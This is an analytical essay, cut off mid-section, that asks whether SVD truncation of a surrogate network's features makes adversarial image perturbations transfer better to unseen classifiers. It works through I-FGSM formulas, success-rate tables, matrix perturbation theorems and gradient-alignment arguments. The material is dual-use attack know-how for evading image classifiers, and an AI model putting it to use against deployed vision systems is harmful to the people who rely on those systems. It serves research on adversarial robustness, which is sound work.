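# Does Low-Rank Feature Compression Make Adversarial Examples Transfer Better?

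## What is being compressed, and what would count as better transfer?

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that classifiers fail on adversarial images far more often than on images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

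Adversarial examples built to fool one neural network often fool others, and may do so even when the architecture and training data differ. This transferability matters for security because an attacker can build an example on a surrogate model, whose parameters are known, and use it against a target model whose parameters are hidden. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, use a strict version of this setting, in which the attacker has full access to the surrogate and sends no queries to the target while building the attack.

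Transfer is unreliable, and several published attacks try to improve it by compressing the surrogate's features, the large table of numbers that an intermediate layer produces from an image. They use linear algebra to reduce this table to its largest component before working out how to change the pixels. The hope is that the large components hold what different networks have in common, while the small ones hold what is specific to the surrogate.

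### Building and scoring an attack

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is its true class and $f$ is the classifier. The loss $L(f(x),y)$ increases as the classifier gives the true class less probability. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the classifier give any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong class $t$ beforehand and tries to make the classifier choose it. Both attacks can change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$.

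For a small perturbation $\delta$ the loss changes almost linearly, by about $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel $i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, this sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its slope. That single step is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues repeated it in small steps of size $\alpha$, which gives the iterative version, I-FGSM:

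$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{s+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\,x_s + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_s), y))\,\}$$

Clipping moves any pixel that is too far from its original value, or outside the valid range of 0 to 255, to the nearest allowed value. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with $t$ and the plus sign with a minus, so each step lowers the loss for the desired class.

The usual limit on the change to each pixel is 16 on the 0–255 scale, about 6% of the range. Kurakin and colleagues stayed at or below 16 because people see such a change as slight noise, if they see it at all. At a limit of 16, they took 20 steps, each moving every pixel by 1. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), uses ten steps of 1.6, so a pixel reaches the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. For targeted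 attacks, they allow 300 steps.

The standard score is the attack success rate, the percentage of test images on which the attack achieves its aim. For an untargeted attack on a set $\mathcal{A}$ of adversarial images this is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{x^{adv}\in\mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x^{adv}) \neq y\big),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For a targeted attack the condition becomes $f(x^{adv}) = t$, which is much harder to meet on a model the attacker has never seen. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of these experiments, has 1,000 classes, and an untargeted attack succeeds there if it merely turns one breed of sled dog into another.

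Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 to build attacks from 1,000 ImageNet-style images, then tried them on other classifiers. These are some of the success rates, in percent. MI-FGSM is I-FGSM with a running average of past gradients, and ViT is a vision transformer, which is based on attention rather than convolution.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
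| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

Going from one step to ten doubles the success rate on the surrogate and lowers it on every other model in the table. The extra steps seem to fit the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that the other networks do not share. Feature truncation is meant to solve this problem, which also makes success on the surrogate poor evidence of transfer.

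The formula counts every wrong answer as a success, including mistakes the target would have made on the clean photograph. On one adversarially trained target (a model whose training data included adversarial examples), all three attacks score between 39.7% and 40.6%, and most of that is probably ordinary error. Comparing two attacks on the same images largely removes the effect of these errors, but a success rate on its own can mislead.

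### From a layer's output to a matrix

For each image, an intermediate layer of a convolutional network outputs a stack of $C$ grids, each $H$ high and $W$ wide. Each grid, or channel, records how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place in the image. Writing each grid as a row of $HW$ numbers and stacking the rows gives a $C \times HW$ matrix, the feature matrix $X$. This loses no information, since the rows can be folded back into grids. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Fusing Logits of Top-1 Decomposed Feature*, do this at a middle layer of Inception-v3, where 768 channels on a 17 × 17 grid give a 768 × 289 matrix.

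The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces in order of size:

$$X = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sigma_i u_i v_i^{T}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0, \qquad M = \min(C, HW).$$

The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. The vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the left and right singular vectors; each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others in its set. Each piece $u_i v_i^T$ has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. In a feature matrix, $v_i$ is a map over the positions in the image, and $u_i$ gives the strength and sign of that map in each channel. The leading component, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T$, is one spatial map repeated through all the channels at different strengths. The attack papers call it "Top-1" or "Rank-1".

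Rank-$k$ truncation keeps the first $k$ pieces and drops the rest, the trailing directions. The squared error, summed over all entries, is $\sigma_{k+1}^2 + \dots + \sigma_M^2$. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other matrix of rank $k$ has a smaller squared error (Musco, 2026, lecture notes for *COMPSCI 514*).

"Compression" is a slightly odd word for what these attacks do, because they reduce the information that reaches the later layers without saving any storage. *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD) and Low-Rank Matrix Approximations* (Roughgarden and Valiant, 2017) explains that low-rank approximation usually saves storage, since a rank-$k$ version of an $m \times n$ matrix takes about $k(m+n)$ numbers to store instead of $mn$. For the Inception-v3 layer and $k=1$, that would be 1,057 numbers instead of 221,952. But the attacker multiplies the pieces back together and feeds a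 full-size matrix to the next layer, and computing the SVD takes extra time.

A small matrix from Embree (2019), in *The Singular Value Decomposition*, shows the whole procedure. Treat it as the features of a tiny layer with three channels (rows) and two positions (columns):

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \\ \sqrt2 & -\sqrt2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^TA = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

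The eigenvalues of $A^TA$ are 4 and 2, and their square roots are the singular values: $\sigma_1 = 2$ and $\sigma_2 = \sqrt2$. The matching eigenvectors are $v_1 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $v_2 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. Dividing $Av_i$ by $\sigma_i$ gives the left vectors, $u_1 = (0,0,1)$ and $u_2 = (1,0,0)$. Put together,

$$A = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ \sqrt2 & -\sqrt2 \end{pmatrix}}_{\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{\sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T}.$$

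Rank-1 truncation keeps the left-hand piece. The squared entries of $A$ add up to 6, and the leading component accounts for 4 of that, so by this measure truncation keeps two thirds of the matrix. But it leaves the third channel unchanged and removes the first completely. If the later layers depended on the first channel to separate two classes, truncation would erase that distinction. Singular values measure the size of a component, and a classifier may well depend on a small one.

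### Four meanings of "low-rank"

Researchers in this area use "low-rank" to describe at least four different objects, and a result about one may not hold for another.

The case above compresses the features of a single image. Each image has its own feature matrix, which changes at every step of the attack because the image changes. Weng and colleagues keep the matrix's leading component. Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, reshape and decompose the features of clean images in the same way, but then subtract the leading component.

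Low-rank compression can also be applied to a layer's weights. Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, replace an $n \times n$ weight matrix with a product $USV^T$ whose inner dimension $r$ is much smaller than $n$. This is compression in the ordinary sense, because it makes the network smaller and reduces the computation needed for each image. It can also make the network more vulnerable to attack. In one of their tests, a one-step gradient attack cut the accuracy of an uncompressed network to 54.96% and that of a plain low-rank version to 43.39%, a loss they try to repair by modifying the training objective. These figures are for attacks on the compressed network, so they don't show whether it would make a good surrogate. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune language models,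 also works on weights. It freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank matrix to add to them.

A perturbation can itself be low-rank. In *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024) force each colour channel of the perturbation to be a product of two thin matrices. At a tenth of the full rank, their attack reduced a standard ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 1.7%, compared with 0.3% for the same kind of attack without the constraint. Restricting the rank therefore weakened the attack only a little, at least against that undefended model.

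Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, go further and argue that perturbations are inherently low-rank. Their proof starts from the Jacobian, a matrix containing the slope of each class score with respect to each pixel value. If the classifier were linear near the image, the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction from the true class to the closest other class would be a multiple of the difference between two rows of the Jacobian. It would therefore lie in a space with no more dimensions than there are classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values.

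The mathematics is correct, but it concerns a different notion of rank from the one Savostianova and colleagues impose. A vector from that 1,000-dimensional space can still have full rank when arranged as an image. I-FGSM also takes the sign of the gradient, which generally moves the step out of the space. Liu and colleagues' experiments are closer to the image-matrix notion of rank. They measured how much an attack changes the singular values of the image's channels and found that about 70% of the relative changes on ImageNet clustered near zero.

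Finally, "low rank" can refer to a low-dimensional subspace that the adversarial perturbations of many images may share. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) builds a matrix with one column per image, where each column is the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer for that image, scaled to length 1. The singular values of this matrix fall off much faster than those of a matrix with random columns, which suggests that a modest number of directions covers most images. The SVD of one image's features cannot show this kind of relation between images, because it includes no other images or networks.

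### The claim to test

The main question concerns truncating the features of a single image inside the surrogate while the attacker builds the attack. If $g$ is the surrogate up to the chosen layer and $h$ is the rest, an ordinary attack follows the gradient of $L(h(g(x)),y)$. The truncated attack follows the gradient of $L(h(T_k(g(x))),y)$, where $T_k$ keeps the $k$ largest components. Both attacks use the same sign operation, step size and clipping. The finished image has no rank constraint, and the target model's features are not truncated, so truncation can only help by changing the pixels in a better direction.

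The hypothesis is that, with the same images, limit and base attack, an attack that uses truncated features should fool unseen models more often than one that uses only full features. An attack that uses both kinds counts as using truncated features here, because Weng and colleagues average the class scores from the two.

The surrogate also has to stay the same. When Awad and colleagues replaced standard surrogates with adversarially trained ones, the average accuracy of adversarially trained targets on the transferred images fell from 48.09% to 13.16%, which means transfer was stronger. A difference that large would hide an improvement of a few points from truncation.

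Averages over "unseen" models should also exclude the surrogate, but published averages often include it. Wang and colleagues report an overall I-FGSM average of 27.7% over 13 models and defences, including the ResNet-50 on which they built the attack. Without that model, the average is about 21.7%.

Untargeted and targeted attacks need separate tests, because Weng and Luo, with different co-authors, reported gains from keeping the leading component in the untargeted case and from removing it in the targeted one. Even a clear improvement would not show why the method works, since perhaps almost any disturbance of the surrogate's features stops the attack from fitting that one network too closely. To credit the leading component in particular, an experimenter would also have to change the features by a similar amount in some other way, such as deleting components at random, and find that this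 helps less.

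## What do low-rank approximation theorems guarantee about an attack?

The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem is the usual reason for choosing the SVD to reduce a matrix's rank, but it does not guarantee a better attack. It guarantees only that truncating the SVD of the surrogate's feature matrix gives the closest matrix of that rank. An attack depends on the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and that direction can differ greatly between two matrices that are close together.

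### From feature error to output error

Besides the squared error, whose square root is the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$, the theorem covers the spectral norm $\|\cdot\|_2$. This is the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1, which equals its largest singular value. For every matrix $B$ of rank at most $k$,

$$\|X-T_k(X)\|_F=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2}\;\le\;\|X-B\|_F, \qquad \|X-T_k(X)\|_2=\sigma_{k+1}\;\le\;\|X-B\|_2 .$$

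The spectral half has a short proof. Because $B$ has rank at most $k$, it sends some unit-length combination $z$ of the $k+1$ vectors $v_1,\dots,v_{k+1}$ to zero. $X$ multiplies the length of any combination of these vectors by at least $\sigma_{k+1}$, so $(X-B)z=Xz$ has length at least $\sigma_{k+1}$. Therefore no $B$ can have a smaller spectral error than the truncation.

To carry this over to the classifier's output, suppose the layers after the cut, $h$, have Lipschitz constant $K$. This means that moving their input by some distance never moves their output by more than $K$ times that distance. Then the logits, the scores a classifier gives each class before turning them into probabilities, satisfy

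$$\|h(X)-h(T_k(X))\|\;\le\;K\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2}.$$

Truncation has the smallest error of any rank-$k$ approximation, so it also gives the smallest bound of this kind. The difference between two logits can change by at most $\sqrt2$ times the length of the change in the logit vector. The network therefore predicts the same class on the truncated features if the highest logit exceeds the next by more than $\sqrt2$ times the right-hand side of the bound.

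Computing the exact constant $K$ is NP-hard, as Khromov and Singh (2023) point out in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, so researchers use an upper bound instead. The standard bound is the product of the largest singular values of each layer's weight matrix. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives it for networks of linear and convolutional layers whose activation functions never increase the distance between two inputs, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), this product is arguably the most popular bound for large networks but can be far too conservative.

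For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found that this product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope they measured on real images. Before training, it was already around $10^{27}$. These figures are for the whole network, and the layers after a middle cut would give a smaller product, but with numbers this large the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

Khromov and Singh argue that the measured slope is much closer than the product bound to the true maximum slope. In a two-dimensional toy problem that they could sample densely, the slope measured on the training data was 136, the steepest slope anywhere was about 144, and the product bound was 389. The measured slope still doesn't quite provide a guarantee for truncated features, because it comes from real images and blends of them, and there may be no photograph that produces a rank-1 feature matrix at the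 chosen layer. In practice, an attacker can skip the bound, run the truncated features through the remaining layers and measure how much the logits change.

### Why the bound stops short of the gradient

Even a tight bound on the outputs would barely constrain the gradient. For example, the functions $a(x)=x$ and $b(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of $a$ is always 1 while the slope of $b$ varies between −9 and 11. An attacker who used the slope of $b$ in place of the slope of $a$ would often step in the wrong direction.

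The Lipschitz constant $K$ limits the gradient's length but not its direction, so two gradients of length $K$ can point in opposite directions. Controlling the direction would require a further assumption, that the gradient changes slowly. ReLU networks violate this assumption because they are linear within each of many regions of their input space, and the gradient jumps at the boundaries between regions. Truncation may move the features across many of these boundaries at once.

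Writing out the chain rule shows where truncation enters. Let $\varphi(X)=L(h(X),y)$ be the loss as a function of the features, and let $J_g$ be the Jacobian of the layers before the cut, which converts pixel changes into feature changes. The two attacks follow

$$\text{ordinary: } J_g^{T}\,\nabla\varphi(X), \qquad\qquad \text{truncated: } J_g^{T}\;DT_k(X)\big[\nabla\varphi(T_k(X))\big].$$

The later layers now compute their gradient at the truncated features, where different ReLU units may be active. That gradient then passes through $DT_k(X)$, the derivative of the truncation, on its way back to the pixels. The theorems can't be used to predict the change in the later layers, which depends on the particular network, but they do give an exact formula for $DT_k$.

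### What truncation does to a gradient

Feppon and Lermusiaux (2017), in *A Geometric Approach to Dynamical Model-Order Reduction*, derived this derivative from the curvature of the set of rank-$k$ matrices. Vu, Chunikhina and Raich (2020), in *Perturbation expansions and error bounds for the truncated singular value decomposition*, reached the same formula by tracking how singular vectors change. The formula is easiest to read if we write a small feature change $\Delta$ in terms of the singular vectors, with $\Delta_{ij}=u_i^T\Delta v_j$.

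If $i$ and $j$ both belong to kept components, $\Delta_{ij}$ passes through unchanged. If both belong to trailing components, it disappears, so changes confined to the trailing directions have no effect on the truncated matrix. For a kept component $i$ and a trailing component $j$, the two mixed entries become

$$\Delta'_{ij}=\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta_{ij}+\sigma_i\sigma_j\,\Delta_{ji}}{\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2}, \qquad \Delta'_{ji}=\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta_{ji}+\sigma_i\sigma_j\,\Delta_{ij}}{\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2}.$$

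These mixed changes tilt a kept direction towards a trailing one. Both factors have the denominator $\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2$, so they grow as the two singular values get closer. The amplification is greatest, at $\sigma_i/(\sigma_i-\sigma_j)$, when the two mixed entries are equal.

| $\sigma_i,\ \sigma_j$ | $\sigma_i^2/(\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2)$ | $\sigma_i\sigma_j/(\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2)$ | Greatest amplification |
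|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| 10, 5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 10, 9 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 10 |

For example, if we add 0.1 to the top right corner of the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 9, the formula predicts that the rank-1 truncation will gain 0.526 in the top right corner and 0.474 in the bottom left, even though that corner of the original matrix is unchanged. The exact gains are 0.524 and 0.471. With diagonal entries 10 and 1, the same addition produces gains of only 0.101 and 0.010.

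Because this derivative is symmetric, the backward pass applies the same rule to gradients. It keeps the part of the gradient that involves only kept components, deletes the part that involves only trailing ones, and rescales the mixed part. For the 768 × 289 feature matrix of Weng and colleagues, rank-1 truncation deletes 767 × 288 = 220,896 of the 221,952 dimensions. The remaining 1,056 correspond to changes in the strength, spatial map or channel pattern of the leading component. This count doesn't determine how much of the gradient lies in those dimensions, since a gradient can lie almost entirely in a few of them or almost entirely outside them.

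The formula holds only if $\sigma_k$ is strictly larger than $\sigma_{k+1}$, and it is accurate only for changes that are small relative to the gap between them. Vu and colleagues tested it on a 4 × 3 matrix with a change of size 0.30, and it predicted the truncated matrix to within 0.0043. It fails in another of their examples, where the truncation keeps two components and the change turns singular values of 2, 2 and 1 into 2, 1.5 and 1.5. The second and third values are then tied, so either component is a valid choice for the second one kept. Feppon and Lermusiaux explain that no derivative can exist at such a tie because the truncated matrix jumps when the two singular values cross. For an attack that keeps one component, a crossing between the two largest values would replace the kept spatial map with one orthogonal to it from one step to the next.

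### How stable is the leading direction?

The features change at every step of an attack, so a method built on their leading direction needs that direction to stay fairly stable. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value can move by more than the spectral norm of the change in the features, but the singular vectors can be much less stable.

*Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) illustrates this with two matrices that are almost identical when $\epsilon$ is small:

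$$\begin{pmatrix}1+\epsilon&0\\0&1-\epsilon\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&\epsilon\\ \epsilon&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The leading eigenvector is $(1,0)$ for the left-hand matrix and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ for the right-hand one, and these are 45 degrees apart however small $\epsilon$ is. The matrices differ only slightly, but the gap between the two eigenvalues is also small, at $2\epsilon$.

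The Davis–Kahan theorem (1970) makes the role of the gap precise for symmetric matrices. In the original version the gap mixes eigenvalues from before and after the change, which makes it awkward to apply. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version that needs only the original matrix. If $\theta$ is the angle between the old and new leading eigenvectors, $E$ is the change and $\lambda_1,\lambda_2$ are the two largest eigenvalues of the original, then

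$$\sin\theta\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|E\|_2}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}.$$

Wedin's theorem (1972) gives the same kind of bound for singular vectors, so it covers feature matrices, which are seldom square. In the simplified form that *Spectral Methods for Data Science* gives, if $\|E\|_2$ is less than about 0.29 times the gap $\sigma_1-\sigma_2$, then neither $u_1$ nor $v_1$ moves by more than $2\|E\|_2/(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)$, once their signs match. For a change of size 0.25, this limits the turn in the leading map to about 3 degrees if the top two singular values are 10 and 1, and to about 29 degrees if they are 10 and 9. The theorem gives no limit if the change is much larger than the gap, which is a concern for the later features because a successful attack is meant to change them substantially.

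Even when the reconstruction error is small, a gap between singular values is still needed to guarantee that the subspace is close to the correct one. For a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 9.99, keeping the second entry instead of the first leaves an error of 10 instead of 9.99, which is nearly the same, but the kept direction is at right angles to the correct one. In *Spectral Perturbation Bounds for Low-Rank Approximation with Applications to Privacy*, Tran, Vishnoi and Vu (2025) warn that the reconstruction error can stay small, or even at zero, while the leading subspace rotates substantially. Their warning concerns private data analysis, where engineers add noise to a matrix before publishing a low-rank version.

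Their own result bounds how far the truncated matrix moves. For a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, if the gap $\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1}$ is at least four times $\|E\|_2$, the rank-$k$ truncation moves by at most a constant (less than 7) times $\|E\|_2\,\lambda_k/(\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1})$. The ratio $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1})$ is also the greatest amplification in the table above. The older bound, which follows from Eckart–Young–Mirsky, is $2(\lambda_{k+1}+\|E\|_2)$. It needs no gap, but it never falls below $2\lambda_{k+1}$, however small $\|E\|_2$ is, so it is a poor guide to the small steps of an attack.

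All of this concerns one matrix and a slightly altered copy of it. Transfer concerns two networks, and their feature matrices are not slightly altered copies. They may have different numbers of channels, and even if the numbers match, channel 12 in one network has no particular relation to channel 12 in the other. Davis–Kahan can still offer a conditional statement. Suppose two networks produce feature matrices $X$ and $Y$ on the same spatial grid. Then $X^TX$ and $Y^TY$ have the same size, one row and one column per position, and their leading eigenvectors are the two networks' leading spatial maps. Yu and colleagues' version gives

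$$\sin\theta\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|X^TX-Y^TY\|_2}{\sigma_1(X)^2-\sigma_2(X)^2}.$$

If $X$ has singular values 10 and 1 and the two products differ by 20 in spectral norm, the leading maps are at most about 24 degrees apart. In general, two networks will have similar leading maps if their features are already similar enough and the gap between the singular values is wide enough. The theorem assumes that the features are similar, so this has to be measured separately.

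### A large component that the score barely uses

Suppose, then, that the gap is wide and the leading direction is perfectly stable. Truncation can still discard what the classifier relies on. Let the feature matrix and the score for the true class be

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad s(X)=0.1\,X_{11}+5\,X_{22}.$$

The score is $1+5=6$. Rank-1 truncation keeps the 10 and drops the 1, which preserves 100/101, or about 99%, of the squared size, but the score falls to 1, losing five sixths of its value. This is consistent with the Lipschitz bound. The constant here is $\sqrt{0.1^2+5^2}\approx 5.001$ and the discarded singular value is 1, so the bound allows a change of up to about 5.001, just above the actual change of 5.

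Truncation distorts the gradient more. The gradient with respect to the two diagonal entries is $(0.1,\,5)$, but it becomes $(0.1,\,0)$ after backpropagation through the truncation. If an attacker could change each entry by up to $\epsilon$, they could lower the score by $5.1\epsilon$ using the full gradient, but by only $0.1\epsilon$ using the truncated one.

There is no mathematical reason why a trained network's important features should be large. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights and bias that produce a channel by 100, and dividing the weights applied to it by 100, leaves every output unchanged. Applying this rescaling to the second channel above gives a feature matrix with diagonal entries 10 and 100, and the score becomes $0.1\,X_{11}+0.05\,X_{22}$, which is still 6. The network computes the same function, and an ordinary attack produces the same image. But the leading component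 now comes from the second channel, so truncation keeps the part of the score that it previously lost.

The ranking of singular components therefore depends partly on how the network scales its channels. In real networks, normalisation layers and penalties on large weights limit that scaling, so a component's size may well carry information about its importance. Any such link would come from training, though, and only experiments can establish it.

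### When dropping part of a gradient helps

Losing part of the surrogate's gradient isn't necessarily bad for transfer, because the attacker's real aim is to raise the loss of a different model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) derives the relation for one small step. Let $s$ be the surrogate's gradient with respect to the pixels and $t$ the target's. If the attack may move the image by a total distance $\epsilon$, it moves along $s$, and the target's loss rises by about

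$$\epsilon\,\frac{s\cdot t}{\|s\|}\;=\;\epsilon\,\|t\|\cos(s,t).$$

An attacker who could see the target would achieve $\epsilon\|t\|$, so the cosine is the fraction of that gain that transfers. Because $\|t\|$ does not depend on the surrogate, truncation can help, to this approximation, only by raising the cosine.

Keeping only the first coordinate of a surrogate gradient $(3,4)$ raises its cosine similarity with a target gradient of $(1,0)$ from 0.6 to 1, but lowers its cosine similarity with a target gradient of $(0,1)$ from 0.8 to 0. The difference comes entirely from the target, since the surrogate and the projection are the same in both cases.

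There is a general rule behind this. Split the surrogate's gradient into a kept part $s_K$ and a discarded part $s_D$ at right angles to it, and let $\rho=\|s_K\|/\|s\|$ be the fraction of the length that remains. The cosine is $(s_K\cdot t+s_D\cdot t)/(\|s\|\|t\|)$ before the projection and $s_K\cdot t/(\rho\|s\|\|t\|)$ after it. The projection therefore helps exactly when

$$s_D\cdot t\;<\;\Big(\frac1\rho-1\Big)\,s_K\cdot t .$$

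The discarded part must agree with the target's gradient sufficiently less than the kept part does. For the gradient $(3,4)$, $\rho$ is 0.6, so the target's second coordinate must be less than half its first. A target with gradient $(2,1)$ breaks even, with a cosine of 0.894 before and after.

Supporters of truncation have in mind the case where the discarded part is specific to the surrogate and unrelated to the target, so $s_D\cdot t$ is about zero. The cosine then grows by a factor of $1/\rho$, which is an improvement of 41% if the discarded part held half the gradient's squared length, but only about half a percent if it held 1%. A large gain thus requires discarding a large part of the gradient, and the singular values of the features don't show how large that part is. In the example with entries 10 and 1, truncation dropped 1% of the squared size of the features and 99.96% of the squared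 length of the gradient.

Truncation can also help in that example, where the surrogate's gradient was $(0.1,5)$. If the target's gradient were $(5,0.1)$, truncation would raise the cosine between the two gradients from 0.04 to almost 1. It would lower the cosine from 1 to 0.02 if the target had the same gradient as the surrogate.

These calculations ignore that, under the usual per-pixel limit, attackers follow only the sign of the gradient. With the gradient $(3,4)$, the full step is $(\epsilon,\epsilon)$ and the projected step is $(\epsilon,0)$. For the target gradient $(1,0)$, both steps raise the loss by $\epsilon$, so the higher cosine does not strengthen the attack. Removing a pixel's gradient helps under this limit only if the surrogate would have moved that pixel in a direction that lowers the target's loss. Truncation also acts on features and reaches the pixels through $J_g^T$,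 so it may flip the signs of many pixels' gradients rather than set a few to zero. Whether those flips raise the target's loss is again an empirical question.

Attacks also take many steps, and the cosine changes along the way. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) treats the difference between models' input gradients as the main obstacle to transfer, and reports that the surrogate's and target's gradients may diverge further after the first few iterations of I-FGSM. *S$^4$ST* (2024) describes a similar problem in targeted attacks, where the surrogate soon becomes almost certain of the desired class, its gradient shrinks, and the attack overfits. Truncation could conceivably slow this divergence even if it barely raised the cosine at the first step. The first-order argument can't show whether it does, because the argument has to be redone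 for the new image at each step.

### The missing premise

Truncation keeps the largest components, but this improves transfer only if other models share those directions and depend on them. Sharing is not enough, because two networks could have the same leading spatial map, say a blob over the main object in the photograph, while one of them classified by small details of texture that the map leaves out. The target's loss has to respond to changes along the truncated gradient. The discarded directions also have to matter less to the target, by the margin in the inequality above, or the attacker would do better to keep them.

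Other low-rank results don't supply this premise. Liu and colleagues derive a low-dimensional space from the Jacobian, but that space is specific to each network. Two 1,000-dimensional spaces can easily be at right angles among 150,528 pixel values. If their orientations were random, a vector from one would have on average only 0.7% of its squared length in the other. Low dimension alone is therefore no reason to expect two networks' spaces to overlap. The result also doesn't concern which components of a feature matrix are large.

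The premise would be fairly easy to test directly. For a set of images and several pairs of networks, an experimenter could compute the surrogate's pixel gradient with and without truncation, then measure the cosine similarity between each version and the target's gradient, both on the clean image and at later steps of the attack. Counting the pixels where the signs agree would account for the per-pixel limit. Weng and colleagues instead assume the premise, based on earlier findings about attention maps and about features that carry over between kinds of image.

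## Do a few shared directions explain transfer between models?

Adversarial perturbations have some low-dimensional structure, and different networks share part of it. But most of the evidence concerns directions in pixel space, often measured for a single network. It doesn't show that other models share and depend on the large components of one surrogate's features, which the argument for compression needs. The best-known results date from 2016 to 2018 and come from networks that are now mostly outdated.

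### One perturbation for many images

*Universal adversarial perturbations* showed that a single small perturbation can change a classifier's answer on most photographs. The algorithm goes through training images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation doesn't change the answer on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that would, then brings the total back within a set size limit. With a limit of 10 per pixel on the 0–255 scale, each perturbation changed the answer of the network it was built on for 78% to 94% of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs.

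They also worked on other networks. These are some of the fooling rates, in percent. The fooling rate counts every changed answer, including the occasional wrong answer that becomes right.

| Built on | VGG-F | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 48.4 | 42.1 | 47.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2 | 78.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| VGG-19 | 64.0 | 53.6 | 77.8 | 58.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 45.5 | 84.0 |

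To explain why one perturbation works on so many images, the same researchers used their matrix of smallest perturbations, one per image. They drew a random vector from the space spanned by its first 100 singular vectors and added it to images not used in the SVD. It fooled the network CaffeNet on nearly 38% of them. A random vector of the same length from the whole pixel space fooled it on about 10%, and an optimised universal perturbation of that length fooled it on 85%.

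So 100 directions, in a space of roughly 150,000 dimensions, account for much of CaffeNet's vulnerability. But all the perturbations in the matrix came from CaffeNet, and the experiment didn't test whether another network's 100 directions would be similar. There also isn't one special direction, since five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet, built from the same images in different orders, were nearly orthogonal to each other, with cosines of at most 0.1.

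A more direct test is to hold the image fixed and vary the network. *PubDef* (2023), a study of defences against transferred attacks, did this with 264 adversarial versions of each CIFAR-10 image (small photographs in ten classes), built on many source models. It analysed the perturbations with principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the average from a set of vectors and then applies the SVD to find the directions in which they vary most. If the perturbations lay close to a small subspace, the first few components would account for most of the variance. For three randomly chosen images, *PubDef* found some evidence of this among perturbations built on robustly trained models. This doesn't settle whether the same is true of the ordinarily trained networks that attackers normally use as surrogates.

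### Counting the directions two networks share

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the adversarial directions around an image and checked how many transferred. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and allowed perturbations of total length up to 5. For each digit, they searched for the largest set of mutually orthogonal perturbations that each fooled the surrogate.

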